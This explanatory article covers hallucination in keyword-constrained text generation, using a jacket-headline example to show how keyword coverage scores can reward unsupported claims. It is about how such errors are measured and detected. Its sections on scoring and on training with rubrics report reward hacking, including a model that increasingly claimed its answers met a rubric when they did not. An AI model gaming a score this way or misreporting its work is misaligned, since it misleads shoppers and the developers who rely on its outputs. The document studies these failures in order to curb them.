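# Hallucination in keyword-constrained text generation

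## Keyword constraints, coverage scores and hallucination

In keyword-constrained text generation, a language model must write a text that contains certain given words. Online shops use it to put search terms into product titles, and job applicants use it to work the wording of a job advertisement into a résumé. A program can instantly check whether the words are there, but it is harder to check whether the text is true, and a model that must use a word may make an unfounded claim to fit it in. Such content is usually called hallucination, which means anything in the output that the source contradicts or does not support. The source is the document, record or data that the text is supposed to report.

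Suppose a shop's record for a product reads "men's jacket, nylon shell, hood, two zip pockets, 420 g". The shop wants one short headline with four required keywords: nylon, hood, waterproof and recycled. The record supports nylon and hood but has no entry on waterproofing or recycled material, so a headline can truthfully apply only two of the four keywords to the jacket.

### How a requirement gets into the text

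A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software around it picks one, and the next step starts from the text with that token added. For a text of n tokens and an input c (here the product record and the instructions), the probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

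No step in this product depends on the words that come later in the headline. If "waterproof" happens to come early, the rest of the headline has to continue from it.

The survey *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) defines a condition as a testable statement about the input and a constraint as a testable statement about the output. A keyword list is therefore a constraint. Models that write from left to right have no natural point at which to apply one, because a keyword could belong anywhere in the text they have yet to generate.

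The simplest way to get keywords into generated text is to ask for them in the prompt. Developers can also change decoding, the step at which software selects each token, or train the model to include the keywords. Lorandi and Belz (2026) compared these approaches in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. They prompted two general models, Llama 2 and Falcon, and also ran BOLT, which adds biases to the token scores during generation, and C BART, a fine-tuned model that inserts and replaces words until the keywords are part of a fluent sentence. The study also covered systems that control sentiment and topic. When all the systems were tested on the same data with the same measures, most results were worse than the original papers had reported, which is a reason to be cautious when comparing scores from different papers.

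A constraint is hard if the software enforces it, so no output can break it, and soft if the developer only requests or rewards it. Prompts are soft constraints, and so are biases like BOLT's, which make a word more likely to appear but don't guarantee it.

Soft constraints can still have a strong effect. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.5, to translate Mandarin sentences, each with a new definition for one familiar noun. One prompt defined the word for "programmer" as "apple". The models used the supplied meaning in 75% of translations, and in 64% even where the rest of the sentence favoured the ordinary meaning. Seven of the nine still used it more than half the time when the prompt told them to ignore new definitions. Some of this is instruction-following, because most of the prompts presented the definition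 as something to follow, and a definition is not quite the same as a required keyword. Still, a word in the prompt evidently gets into the output quite easily, even when the source text favours a different one.

### Coverage and success rate

Keyword coverage is the share of required keywords that appear in the output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, use it alongside a stricter all-or-nothing measure, the instance success rate:

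coverage = required keywords that appear in the output ÷ all required keywords

success = 1 if every required keyword appears, otherwise 0

Averaging the second number over many outputs gives a percentage. The headline "Men's nylon jacket with hood" has a coverage of 2/4, or 50%, and a success of 0.

The gap between coverage and success rate grows with the length of the list. A model that covers each keyword with probability 0.95, independently of the others, covers all of four keywords 81% of the time and all of fifteen only 46%. Li and colleagues measured a much steeper fall for GPT-3.5, from 98% success with three keywords to 13% with fifteen. On short lists, the older models already did well. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Chen and Wan, 2023) reports 99.33% coverage and 97.26% success for GPT-4, against 94.69% and 82.15%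 for the small Llama 2 model.

Coverage scores differ in how they decide whether a keyword appears. Chen and Wan accept any inflected form, so "hoods" would count as "hood", while other scores require the exact word. Lorandi and Belz average four scores, including "Any", which requires only one keyword, and "All", which requires every keyword. A text with one keyword out of four gets 100% on "Any", 0% on "All", and 25% on ordinary coverage. On the CommonGen leaderboard of the USC INK Lab, a research group at the University of Southern California, the "Coverage" column shows the all-or-nothing rate rather than ordinary coverage.

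Every version of the coverage formula uses only the keyword list and the output. If the shop corrected its record to "cotton shell, no hood", every possible headline would therefore keep the same coverage.

### CommonGen, a task without a source

The best-known coverage test has no source text. In *CommonGen*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2019) gave models three to five everyday words, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, and asked for one sentence about an ordinary scene. A good answer is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". The man is not on the list, but somebody has to throw the frisbee, and Lin and colleagues treat adding suitable people and places (they mention "woman" and "gym") as part of the skill being tested.

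Without a source, hallucination can only mean false content, and even that meaning hardly applies here, because the sentence does not describe any particular dog. The sentence can be judged for plausibility but not for faithfulness, so a high CommonGen score does not measure faithfulness.

A sentence can include all the required words and still not make sense. For example, "Dog throws a frisbee" makes the dog the thrower. Lin and colleagues tested several systems, including ConstLeven, which has a mechanism for including required words. It reached 94.51% coverage, against 79.09% for GPT-2, but when five graduate students ranked the outputs for plausibility, ConstLeven came first in 3.2% of cases and GPT-2 in 21.5%. The USC INK Lab's leaderboard shows a similar reversal among chat models. Llama 2 7B included all the words more often than Yi-34B did (88.56% against 80.11%), but GPT-4-turbo,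 acting as judge, rated Llama 2's sentences at least equal to human ones less often (15.44% against 39.44%).

Other researchers have exploited or guarded against the gap between including a keyword and using it meaningfully. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) instructed models to write nonsensical sentences that included every required word. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) asked human raters whether a sentence included the words "meaningfully", which a word count cannot measure.

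By 2025, strong models could fit a few common words into a sentence almost every time. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested 36 models on sets of four words. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, covered 98.91% of the words, but the figure dropped to about 75% when the words also had to come in a set order. These results don't show how a model handles four words together with a product record.

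### Faithfulness, factuality and support

Faithfulness means that the output agrees with its source, and factuality means that it agrees with the world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the input puts Google's founding year at 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. Either mismatch could occur with the jacket. If it is waterproof but somebody forgot to enter this, a "waterproof" headline is factual but unfaithful. If it weighs 480 g but the shop recorded 420 g because its scale was off, "420 g" is faithful but false.

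*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that testing for hallucination requires only the evidence the model was meant to use, while testing factuality requires some outside authority. *HalluLens* (2025) faults earlier surveys for conflating hallucination with factuality.

A hallucination can contradict the source or add something the source doesn't support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hotel whose record lists a moderate price range but no location. Text that puts the hotel in a high price range contradicts the record, while text that places it in San Diego is unsupported. For the jacket, "300 g" would contradict the source and "waterproof" is unsupported. Researchers often call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, but "contradicted" and "unsupported"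 are safer terms because researchers define the other two differently. *The Map of Misbelief*, for example, uses "extrinsic" for failures to recall the training data.

Researchers still disagree about whether an unsupported addition is always an error. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles. More than 70% of the summaries from each of four systems contained hallucinations. So did 77% of the summaries written by BBC journalists, mostly because the journalists knew things that were not in the article, such as the year of a mayoral election. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but over 90% of the outside material that the systems added was wrong. That error rate comes from 2020 systems and will not carry over to current ones. Maynez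 and colleagues would allow additions that are true and improve the summary. Ji and colleagues note that most researchers are more cautious, because a reader cannot verify such additions from the source.

The wary view seems right for jackets and résumés. Unlike the year of an election, which is public knowledge, the details of a particular jacket or applicant are normally available to the model only from the source, so anything it adds is a guess.

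Advertising research has examples of both sorts of error. *Attract me to Buy* (2022) describes a model that could name Nike in an advertisement for Adidas shoes, a contradiction. In *Design Your Ad* (2026), human raters reject any text with a selling point that is not on the product's list. They rejected one for a learning device, apparently because it replaced the listed "Smart Eye Care Mode" with "Blue Light Protection". They also rejected a text for baby rice crackers that strung together all the listed selling points, which made it faithful and complete but unreadable. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) cites a 2022 finding of hallucinations in roughly 5 to 10% of generated advertising texts. That figure does not separate errors caused by a keyword requirement from errors the model would have made anyway.

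Keyword requirements appear in tasks of this kind. A sample task in *IFHierBench* (2026), a test of instruction following, asks for a short news brief on a given article, with "report" and "policy" in the headline. If the article is not about a policy, a check for those words will not detect the mismatch. One prompt in *E-GEO* (2025), a testbed for getting products ranked higher by AI systems, invites the model to add keywords that such systems favour but tells it not to alter the factual content.

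### How the jacket headline can go wrong

Here are six headlines for the jacket, with the coverage each would get.

| Headline | Coverage | Content the record does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Men's nylon jacket with hood | 2 of 4 | None |
| Waterproof jacket in recycled nylon, with hood | 4 of 4 | Waterproof, recycled |
| Jacket with nylon lining and hood | 2 of 4 | Nylon lining |
| Nylon jacket with hood that folds into the collar | 2 of 4 | Folding hood |
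| Nylon jacket with hood. Compare our waterproof and recycled models | 4 of 4 | Nothing about this jacket |
| Nylon jacket with hood, not waterproof, not recycled | 4 of 4 | Both denials |

Unless some other part of the score takes points off for unsupported content, the accurate headline in the top row ties for last place.

The obvious error is asserting an unsupported keyword, as in "waterproof jacket in recycled nylon". This raises keyword coverage from 2 of 4 to 4 of 4, whereas the nylon lining and the folding hood leave it at 2 of 4.

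In the nylon lining example, the model attached a supported keyword to the wrong part. The record lists nylon as the material of the shell. Summarization systems make the same kind of error. One system in the study by Maynez and colleagues called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", although in the source article Khan was a likely candidate and Boris Johnson held the office. Removing unsupported words from the keyword list would not prevent these errors, because the source supports every word involved.

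The model invented the folding hood to connect two supported keywords, "nylon" and "hood", in a lively phrase. The example of the man with the frisbee involves the same kind of invention, but here the jacket is real, and a customer may try to fold the hood away.

A keyword can also count as covered when the text does not apply it to the product. "Compare our waterproof and recycled models" does not describe this jacket, but a word-matching program gives it the same full score as the headline that calls the jacket waterproof. The sentence arguably implies that the shop has such models, which the record does not show, and a hasty shopper might take the jacket for one of them.

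"Not waterproof" is as unsupported as "waterproof", because the entry is missing and the nylon may have a coating that nobody recorded. "Waterproof rating not stated" would be accurate and would cover the keyword, but few shops would want it as a headline.

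## Why a coverage score can reward invention

The false headline "Waterproof jacket in recycled nylon, with hood" scores higher on coverage alone than the accurate "Men's nylon jacket with hood". A shop could deduct points for unsupported claims, and simple arithmetic can illustrate roughly how large the deduction would need to be. The arithmetic compares the scores of possible headlines under a given rule, but doesn't predict how often a real model writes them.

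### The price of an unsupported claim

If a list has n required keywords and the source supports s of them, a text that asserts every keyword it mentions can faithfully cover at most s/n of the list. Higher coverage requires an unsupported claim.

Let the score be coverage minus a penalty λ for each unsupported claim that a checker detects, and let d be the probability that the checker detects any given one. A text that asserts all s supported keywords and k unsupported ones then has this expected score:

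expected score = (s + k)/n − λdk = s/n + k(1/n − λd)

Each invention adds 1/n to the score through coverage and subtracts λd on average, so it raises the expected score when 1/n is greater than λd. The average gain is the same for every invention, so if inventing "waterproof" raises the expected score, inventing "recycled" does too.

For the jacket, n is 4 and s is 2, which makes each keyword worth 0.25.

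| Penalty λ | Detection probability d | Accurate headline | Headline with both inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A penalty of 0.2 is too small to discourage invention, even with a perfect checker. A penalty of 0.3 is large enough, but only while the checker works well. If the checker misses half of the false claims, a model can again score higher by inventing them.

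The threshold depends on the length of the keyword list, not on how much of it the source supports. With fifteen keywords, each is worth about 0.07, and a penalty of 0.1 with perfect detection is enough. With a single required keyword, the penalty has to exceed 1. A penalty tuned on long lists may therefore do very little on short ones.

Raising λ can compensate for a weak checker, but checkers also flag true claims by mistake. If that happens with probability f, a supported keyword adds only 1/n − λf to the score, and with a very large λ the highest-scoring headline leaves out nylon and hood too. The penalty has to lie between 1/(nd) and 1/(nf), where d is the probability that the checker catches a false claim. For a checker that catches half of the false claims and flags a tenth of the true ones, the range for the jacket is 0.5 to 2.5. If the checker flags true and false claims equally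 often, no penalty can discourage false claims without also discouraging true ones.

### All-or-nothing scores

Under the all-or-nothing success measure, the accurate headline and an empty one both score 0. Inventing only "waterproof" still leaves the success score at 0 and risks a penalty. Inventing all n − s missing keywords, however, gives an expected score of 1 − λd(n − s), which is above 0 whenever λd is below 1/(n − s).

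For the jacket, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5. A penalty of 0.3 with perfect detection was enough under ordinary coverage but is now too small, because the headline with both inventions scores 0.4 and the accurate one scores 0.

The incentive is strongest when the source supports nearly the whole list, and a list with one unsupported keyword is easy to overlook. If the record also mentioned recycled nylon, one false word would raise the score from 0 to 1, and λd would have to exceed 1 to outweigh that gain. Under ordinary coverage, the same word would add only 0.25.

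### Leaving out a keyword as a form of abstention

A similar argument explains why models guess at facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". It proves that abstaining is never the best response to such a test, whatever the model believes about the answer. This is because some answer must be correct and the number of possible answers is finite, so at least one has some chance of earning the point. Even a random guess at somebody's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

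Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is IFEval, which checks whether a text follows instructions such as "do not use any commas" or a minimum word count.

Leaving "waterproof" out of the headline is a kind of abstention, which earns nothing under a coverage score. The incentive to invent is stronger here than in a quiz, because a quiz guess earns a point only if it is right, while "waterproof" earns its 0.25 whether or not the jacket keeps out water. A model that knew all the answers would have no reason to guess in a quiz, but a model that correctly reads the jacket's record and sees no entry on waterproofing still gains by making the claim, so better reading skills would not remove the incentive.

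The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being correct then has this expected score:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

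A shop could grade keywords the same way, with a point for each supported keyword, nothing for an omitted one and a deduction for an unsupported one. The model would then gain by writing "waterproof" only if its confidence that the record supports the word were above t. This would help with borderline records, such as one that lists a "water-repellent coating". However, the grader would have to judge whether the record supports each keyword, and a program that matches words can't do that.

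The proof by Kalai and colleagues shows which response scores best, but not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from grading. It also treats each response as simply right or wrong. For longer texts, they suggest counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, so a headline with two invented details would score no worse than a headline with one. They acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural.

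### Recall without precision

In information retrieval, recall is the share of the wanted items that a search finds, and precision is the share of the found items that are wanted. Keyword coverage is a form of recall because it measures how much of the keyword list appears in the text. Whatever else the text contains doesn't affect the score.

Developers have run into the same problem with rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) marks each item as satisfied or not. Training then tries to increase the reward, which is the weighted share of satisfied items. If all items have equal weight and each asks for one word, this reward is keyword coverage. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eat Your Precision* that a rubric reward deducts nothing for redundant or incorrect content unless an item covers that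 fault.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight is for including something in the response and 8.6% is for avoiding something. A model can often satisfy an item that requires a fact by listing relevant content, whether or not that content is correct.

Ryu and colleagues, who saw precision fall as recall rose when they trained a model on coverage alone, add a precision term to the reward. They split the answer into units of about a sentence and count the share that are both necessary and factually correct. They then combine precision P and recall R in a weighted harmonic mean, which with equal weights is

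F₁ = 2PR/(P + R)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so high coverage cannot make up for very low precision.

This would help with the jacket but would not quite solve the problem. Suppose each asserted keyword counts as one claim, precision is the share of those claims that the record supports, and recall is still coverage of all four keywords.

| Unsupported keywords asserted | Recall | Precision | F₁ |
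|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
| One | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.71 |
| Both | 4/4 | 2/4 | 0.67 |

The highest-scoring headline contains one false claim, and the accurate headline ties with the one that contains two. Ryu and colleagues also tried a version of the score that gives recall more weight, setting the weighting parameter β to 1.25. For the jacket, that version would give the headline with two false claims 0.72 and the accurate one 0.62.

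Recall still gives credit for words the record does not support. If it counted only "nylon" and "hood" as wanted words, the accurate headline would score 1 on both measures. Ryu and colleagues used rubrics for medical questions, which are presumably less prone to this problem because a correct answer can usually include most of the items in the rubric.

### Inventions that leave the score unchanged

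Coverage neither rewards nor penalises an invention like the folding hood, which adds no keyword.

*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz et al., 2026) describes a similar gap in training models to summarise. The models read a long document or conversation piece by piece and keep a running summary of limited length. Part of the reward measures how well another model can use the summary to predict a target, such as the answers to later questions. According to the paper's lemma on hallucination, a model trained only on this part of the reward could fill the rest of the summary with plausible text that has no basis in the source.

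Their argument divides the summary into a relevant part, z_Y, which comes from the source, and filler, z_noise, which the model makes up to go with it. Let H(Y | z) stand for the uncertainty about the target Y that remains after reading z. The filler carries no further information about the target, so

H(Y | z_Y, z_noise) = H(Y | z_Y)

and the reward is the same with or without it. There is often plenty of room for filler. If the target were only the answers to five questions with four options each, 10 bits would be enough to encode it. A summary of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could encode more than 8,000 bits.

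For keywords, the lemma applies to inventions like the folding hood but not to "waterproof", because that word raises the coverage score. The lemma is also more relevant to a product description of several paragraphs than to a headline with the same four keywords, because a headline has little room for extra words.

Whether a model uses the room a coverage score leaves for invention depends on what it tends to write. Jeong and colleagues argue that it tends to write whatever sounds likely, but their experiments give mixed support. They compared their full method with a version without the reward term for staying close to the source. The version without the term had more fabricated or distorted claims in conversations (6.48% against 4.27%) but fewer on scientific papers (0.56% against 1.06%).

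The term compares each summary token's probability with and without the source. An unsupported claim should be no more probable with the source, so it adds nothing to the score or lowers it. Jeong and colleagues rejected the reverse test, which measures how well a model can reconstruct the source from the summary, because adding a false sentence to true ones may not lower that score. A shop applying their comparison to headlines would have to exclude the keyword list, because the list alone would make "waterproof" more probable, whatever the record contained.

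### Breadth of generation is something else

The conflict between faithfulness and coverage is a different problem from the trade-off between hallucination and "breadth" that several theoretical papers from 2026 study, though the two sound much alike.

The papers build on a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. Here a "language" is an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce an unrevealed string from the language. Any output outside the language is a hallucination. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) defines the hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps with an incorrect output. Breadth is the share of the language's strings that the algorithm ever produces.

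Allowing a little hallucination can sometimes greatly increase breadth. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) gave each string a deadline and counted it only if the algorithm produced it in time. They constructed a collection of languages for which no algorithm that eventually stops hallucinating can guarantee a breadth above zero, however generous the deadlines. An algorithm allowed to keep hallucinating at a rate that shrinks towards zero can reach a breadth of one half, provided the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's position in the order. One half is the maximum because the adversary can always get to half of the strings first.

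In other cases, hallucination does not help. Panigrahi and colleagues constructed a collection that an algorithm can generate with finitely many errors but zero breadth, and proved that no amount of hallucination increases the breadth. They also showed that for any hallucination rate above zero, some collection can be generated at that rate but not at a lower one.

For the jacket, the language could be all the truthful headlines about it. Breadth would then be the share of those headlines that the model eventually writes. A model that only ever wrote "Men's nylon jacket with hood" would have almost no breadth and would never hallucinate, and the shop would probably be satisfied, since it needs only one headline. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) defines breadth and hallucination rate for models that sample strings at random, and its breadth also concerns the range of valid strings rather than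 required words.

The errors also have different causes. In the game, the algorithm errs because it isn't told which language the adversary picked. In the jacket example, the conflict remains even when the model has the whole record, because no headline that is true to the record can assert all four keywords. The theorems therefore don't prove that keyword coverage and faithfulness conflict, and they don't establish how much hallucination a keyword list will cause.

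### When the incentive affects the text

A coverage score can encourage invention only when a developer uses it to train a model, choose between models or prompts, or select the highest-scoring of several drafts. If the shop only calculates coverage for a monthly report, the score doesn't affect the headlines.

Choosing the draft with the highest coverage can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose that in 5% of its drafts a model invents facts to include both keywords, and that otherwise it writes the accurate headline. If the shop generates 20 independent drafts and keeps the one with the highest coverage, it will publish an invented headline whenever at least one draft contains the inventions. The probability of that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though the model's error rate per draft is still 5%.

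This assumes that the model can produce the invented text, since selection and training can only reinforce headlines that the model produces. The assumption seems safe for ordinary adjectives, because strong models reliably work a few common words into a sentence. Training can also include a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour, and if the original model very rarely invents text, that penalty may outweigh the gain in coverage.

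The model might also get the points without making a false claim about the jacket, by writing "Nylon jacket with hood. Compare our waterproof and recycled models". Which headline it writes depends on its tendencies and on the length limit. The false headline has seven words and this one has ten, so a tight limit favours the false one.

A penalty for unsupported claims counteracts the reward for invention. With λ at 0.3 and a perfect checker that looks only for false claims about the jacket, the false headline scores 0.4, the accurate one 0.5 and the one with the comparison 1. The penalty removes the false claim's advantage, but the comparison headline scores highest even though it is stuffed with irrelevant keywords.

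Models sometimes find such shortcuts in training. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. Such a claim is also false, but it is easier to produce than an invented derivation. To measure how much these claims had raised scores, the researchers regraded the suspicious answers with a judge model that had to quote supporting text for each content item it marked as satisfied. They removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

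## Measuring hallucination in short constrained texts

The calculations so far assume that a checker is available. In practice, someone has to split the output into claims, compare each claim with the source and choose the denominator for the hallucination rate. For texts as short as a headline, these choices can change which of two systems scores better.

### Claims, words or headlines

The headline "Waterproof jacket in recycled nylon, with hood" contains four claims: the jacket is waterproof, it contains nylon, the nylon is recycled, and the jacket has a hood. The record supports only the nylon and the hood, so the hallucination rate is 50% when counted by claim (two of four), 29% by word (two of seven), and 100% by headline (one of one).

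Researchers use all of these units. In *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026), which tests answers to advertising customers' questions, experts count an answer as one hallucinated case if it has any unsupported content.

Suppose two systems each write 100 headlines, and every unsupported claim falls in a different headline.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 150 | 300 |
| Unsupported claims | 15 | 24 |
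| Hallucination rate per claim | 10% | 8% |
| Hallucination rate per headline | 15% | 24% |
| Supported claims per headline | 1.35 | 2.76 |

System B has a lower rate of unsupported claims, but more of its headlines contain at least one because it makes twice as many claims per headline. If each claim is unsupported with probability r, independently of the others, a headline with m claims has at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (1 − r)^m. For three claims with r = 8%, this probability is 22%.

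A shop that must withdraw every headline with a false claim should look at the rate per headline. The rate per claim is better for judging how reliable individual claims are. Neither rate shows that B's headlines also contain about twice as many true claims, so the table includes this in its last row.

A hundred headlines per system is also a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals for the rates per headline are about 9% to 23% for A and 17% to 33% for B, so chance alone could explain the gap.

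### The slot error rate

Before chatbots, researchers often tested text generators on records with fixed fields, or slots. In the E2E challenge, systems turned restaurant records into short descriptions. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, scored them with the slot error rate:

slot error rate = (missed + added + wrong values + repeated) ÷ slots in the record

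Added slots and wrong values are hallucinations. Missed slots are omissions, and repetitions are merely clumsy.

One record had three slots: the name Cotto, the type "coffee shop" and the location near The Bakers. One system called Cotto "a place near The Bakers", which leaves out the type. Another gave the type and the location but added "a low price range", and a third called the coffee shop a pub. Each made one error, so each has a slot error rate of 1/3. One crowd worker rated the quality of all three outputs almost equally, giving 85 to both the omission and the invented price range, and 82 to the pub.

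For keyword constraints, this sum hides the most important trade-off, which is between omitting information and inventing it. A system that replaces ten omissions with ten inventions keeps the same slot error rate, so the trade-off shows up only when the two are counted separately. A pattern-matching script found added information in none of the outputs of a system called Zhang, but missing information in 73% of them. For another system, Harv, it found added information in 16% and missing information in 44%. Dušek and colleagues observe that systems that hallucinated less tended to omit more, although a few did well on both measures.

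The formula also varies between papers. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019) leaves out repetitions, which lowers the rate for a repetitive system. *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* (2019) points out that the result can exceed 100%, because a text can contain more errors than the record has slots.

### Matching words and testing entailment

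The simplest detectors look for words, names or phrases from the source. They work best when the source has few fields and there are few ways to express each one, but even then they make mistakes. *Semantic Noise Matters* checked its matching script by hand on 200 texts and found an error rate of 4.2% per slot. Because each text has several slots, the script made at least one error in 19.5% of the texts. A detector's error rate, like a model's, therefore depends on whether errors are counted per slot or per text.

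In the E2E challenge, the script passed every output of TUDA, a system that filled in handwritten templates, while crowd workers reported added information in 19% of them. Some of those reports are probably mistaken, because nobody checked the workers' answers. But the script may also have missed errors, because TUDA's few templates happened to fit the script's patterns well.

Matching can produce both false positives and false negatives. A strict matcher would flag "hooded" because the record contains only "hood". It would pass "men's jacket, 420 g nylon hood" because every word comes from the record, even though 420 g is the weight of the whole jacket.

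Some measures treat new wording itself as a warning sign. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, take the share of word pairs in a summary that are not in the source, cube it, and divide by the same figure for a human-written summary. They call a result above 2 a high hallucination risk. This put 22 of 50 news summaries by the model Pegasus at high risk, but the measure can't show whether those 22 contained anything false. It is useful for choosing texts to review, but it is a poor way to compute a hallucination rate for headlines because they nearly always reword the record.

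An entailment model classifies whether one text follows from another. It can accept "hooded" and, if it works well, reject the 420-gram hood. Katwe and colleagues object that one such detector, FactCC, gives only a yes-or-no verdict per sentence, without grading the range from mild paraphrase to complete fabrication. Headlines pose another problem because they are often not sentences. Rewriting each claim as a sentence, such as "The jacket has a hood", probably helps but can introduce errors.

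### Judge models

Judge models can handle paraphrase and fragments, and they have become a common choice. Their measured performance depends on the material and on how researchers report agreement.

*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) compared three judge models with one of its authors on 100 short shopping queries that a language model had written. The author marked 25 of the queries as hallucinated.

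| Judge model | Agreement with the author | Cohen's κ | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 91% | 0.78 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 85% | 0.66 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 0.57 | 43 |

All three flagged too much. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the hallucination rate would be 43% instead of 25%, despite 80% agreement. The queries came from a "universal-fail" subset, so neither rate describes shopping queries in general.

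Even these agreement figures are somewhat generous. The author first labelled the queries without seeing the three judges' verdicts, and these labels matched the majority verdict in 72 cases. The author then rechecked only the 16 cases where all three judges disagreed with the label and corrected 11 slips, which raised the figure to 83. The slips were apparently real, such as a missed constraint, but a review limited to disagreements can't find cases where the author and the judges made the same mistake.

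Cohen's κ, the third column of the table, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater flagged texts at random at their own overall rate. Correcting for chance agreement matters when hallucinations are rare. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of shopping assistants, found high raw agreement between its two human annotators but lower κ on some measures, because most labels were "Pass".

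In a larger study from Amazon, *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) generated 150,000 short advertisements for 10,000 search keywords. Human reviewers rejected 2.79% of them. An automatic evaluator that combined a judge model with fixed rules agreed with the reviewers in 89.57% of cases, less often than an evaluator that accepted every advertisement would have (97.21%).

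Of all the advertisements, the evaluator rejected 8.90% that people had accepted and accepted 1.53% that people had rejected. People rejected 2.79% in total, and the evaluator also rejected about 45% of those (1.26% of all advertisements). These figures give a κ of roughly 0.16, which is low.

None of these figures is a hallucination rate, though. Nearly half of the human rejections were for irrelevance, and only 13.92% were for an "over claim", or about 0.4% of all the advertisements. A study that reports only "acceptance" may be measuring mostly something other than hallucination.

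Balanced samples avoid the problem of rare errors. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had two annotators label individual claims from AI search answers, using a sample in which one judge model had marked about half the claims as unsupported. Three judge models agreed with one annotator on 80.4 to 90.2% of claims and with the other on 90.1 to 95.0%. The annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of a shared set of 49 claims. With that much disagreement between annotators, it's hard to tell whether the judge or the person is wrong when they differ.

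Detection accuracy is lower on harder material. FaithBench consists of difficult news summaries, chosen because detectors often disagreed about them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a small judge model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reached a balanced accuracy of 71.9% on FaithBench, where guessing would give 50%.

A judge's errors on individual claims also add up within a headline. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, independently, it will flag about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) of headlines with four claims, all supported. The hallucination rate per headline may then reflect the judge's false alarms more than the model's hallucinations.

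### Human annotation

Human labels, which researchers usually treat as the standard for testing detectors, also contain systematic errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four collections of summaries in which people had labeled each summary as a whole as faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so the label should depend on the worst sentence.

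Five judge models labeled every sentence, to test whether the human label for a summary tracked its worst sentence or the average one. The human label tracked the average more closely with all five judges on two of the collections, and with three of the five on the other two. People apparently tend to pass a summary that is mostly right. An annotator then reread 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries people had passed, and found 61 unfaithful.

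Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within sentences, where people passed some that contained an unsupported smaller claim. Annotators may be just as lenient with a headline that has three true details and one false one, so there is good reason to ask them about each claim separately.

Annotators also disagree with each other. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), their agreement on whether a text about an image contained any hallucination ranged from 0.41 to 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement) across sets of texts.

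When errors are rare, annotators' mistakes can outnumber them. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of their reviewers' decisions and found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were mistakes. At those rates, about 4.9% of all the advertisements deserved rejection, but the reviewers rejected only 2.79%. They wrongly accepted more advertisements than they rejected.

### Inputs with a known gap

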